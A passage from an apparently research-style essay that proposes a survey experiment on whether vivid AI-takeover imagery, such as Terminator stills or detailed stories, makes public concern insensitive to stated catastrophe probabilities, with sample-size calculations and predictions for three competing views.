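The study is only loosely relevant to takeover imagery, however. Every article carried the same picture, and participants rated the risk as they perceived it, which could include how bad an accident would be as well as how likely. Someone who disliked robots might have rated them as both risky and worthless. Brauner and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately, and the difference between the two coefficients could be due to chance.

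Their results do include something like crowding out. Among people who had read a negative article, those who saw more risk gave less weight to the robots' benefits. A frightening story about AI could likewise leave people attentive to the odds of disaster but less interested in what they would lose by banning the technology.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have varied both the stated probability of an AI catastrophe and how vividly it is described. An experiment could give each person one of three probabilities, such as 0.01%, 1% or 10%, in either a vivid or an abstract message. The lowest figure is useful because it falls below the break-even point for the hypothetical $100 billion law.

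If the vivid message tells a detailed story and then gives "this" a 10% chance, a thoughtful reader will find the figure absurd, because such a specific plot can't be that likely. The message should instead give the probability of extinction caused by AI in general, then offer the story as one way it could happen. The abstract message would contain the same sentence about probability, followed by general text about the same outcome that is as long as the story.

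Researchers should also test pictures separately from stories. A third version could combine the abstract text with a still from a *Terminator* film. If it had the same effect as the vivid story, the robot would probably be the cause. Otherwise, the story's victims and events would be the likelier cause. Adding this version would raise the number of groups from six to nine.

Several further questions would help to interpret the answers:

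- **Belief.** After rating their concern, people would say how likely they think the catastrophe is.
- **Severity.** They would estimate how many people would die, which would show whether the vivid message conveyed a worse event.
- **Seriousness.** They would say whether the message seemed like a real warning or like science fiction.
- **Vividness.** A separate group would rate this, since in Ward's study readers who were already worried may have found the stories more vivid.

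Every group would also see the same list of familiar risks for comparison.

The outcomes would be concern on a scale from 0 to 100, support for a specific law, and the extra tax a person would pay each year to halve the risk. The tax answers have no maximum, so one extreme answer can distort the average. If one person in a group of 784 typed $1,000,000, the group's average would rise by about $1,275. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing medians or logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, so they would need to decide in advance how to treat people who answer zero.

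### How many people it would need

The simplest experiment has four groups, and each group sees one of two stated probabilities with either an abstract or a vivid description. For each description, the slope is the rise in average concern from the lower probability to the higher one. The experiment has to estimate the difference between the two slopes, which depends on all four group averages. If each group has n people, the standard error of that difference is 2/√n standard deviations.

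Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. That requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance at the usual 5% level, plus 0.84 for the power). If the true difference is d standard deviations, the number of people in each group is therefore

n = (2.8 × 2 / d)²

| Difference in slopes (standard deviations) | The same difference on a 0–100 scale | People in each group | Total |
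|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 points | 87 | about 350 |
| 0.2 | 5 points | 784 | about 3,100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 3,136 | about 12,500 |

The middle column assumes that answers typically lie 25 points from the average. The first row matches the invented example near the start, in which vividness flattened a 20-point slope to 5 points.

Real effects are likely to be much smaller than that. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, replacing a sentence praising AI with a warning about the end of humanity moved opinion by only 0.17 standard deviations. Changing 1% to 10% within a warning could easily do less. Vividness can at most remove the effect of the stated probability, unless it makes concern fall as the odds rise. If a higher probability raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations among people who read an abstract message, an experiment with 3,100 people would have 80% power only if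 vividness removed that increase completely. If vividness halved the increase, researchers would need 12,500 people for the same power.

A wider range of probabilities would help, because concern should rise more between 0.01% and 10% than between 1% and 10%. The six-group design covers the wider range. If concern rises by the same amount each time the probability increases tenfold, the design would need about 4,500 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations across the whole range.

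Inattention would increase the required sample size again. If only 70% of people noticed the stated probability, whichever message they read, a true difference of 0.2 would shrink to 0.14, and the four-group design would need about 6,400 people instead of 3,100. Samples of this size are large but practical. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third experiment alone.

### What each view predicts

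The three views make different predictions for the six groups.

| View | Abstract message | Vivid message | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid imagery crowds out probability | Concern rises with the odds | Concern is high at all three odds | Believed probability still rises with the odds |
| Abstract warnings are ignored and vividness corrects this | Concern is low at all three odds | Concern rises with the odds | Offers to pay also rise with the odds, but only for the vivid message |
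| A flat response can be reasonable | Support for the law is similar at 1% and 10% | The same | Offers to pay rise with the odds, or believed probability hardly changes |

If readers of the vivid message are about equally concerned whatever probability they are given, their answers to the questions about belief and seriousness would help show whether the story changed their estimates, made them dismiss the danger or led them to neglect probability.

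If vivid imagery raised concern by the same amount at every stated probability, campaigners might welcome it, but it would not support the second view, which requires concern to rise more steeply with the stated probability among readers of the vivid message.

The comparison between 0.01% and 1% is the most informative one for the third view, provided that everyone reads what the law would cost and how much it would reduce the risk. If support for the $100 billion law is the same at 0.01% as at 10%, and people believed the figures, the threshold defence fails for that law.

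Different views might also hold for different people. Young and Carpenter's results suggest that takeover imagery could have a stronger effect on science fiction fans, so researchers should also ask participants about films. They should do it in a separate survey some weeks earlier, because a question about killer robots just before the experiment would put the imagery into everyone's mind, including the people assigned to read an abstract warning. Even with the four-group design, researchers would need about 12,500 people, half of them fans, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in flattening between fans and everyone else.
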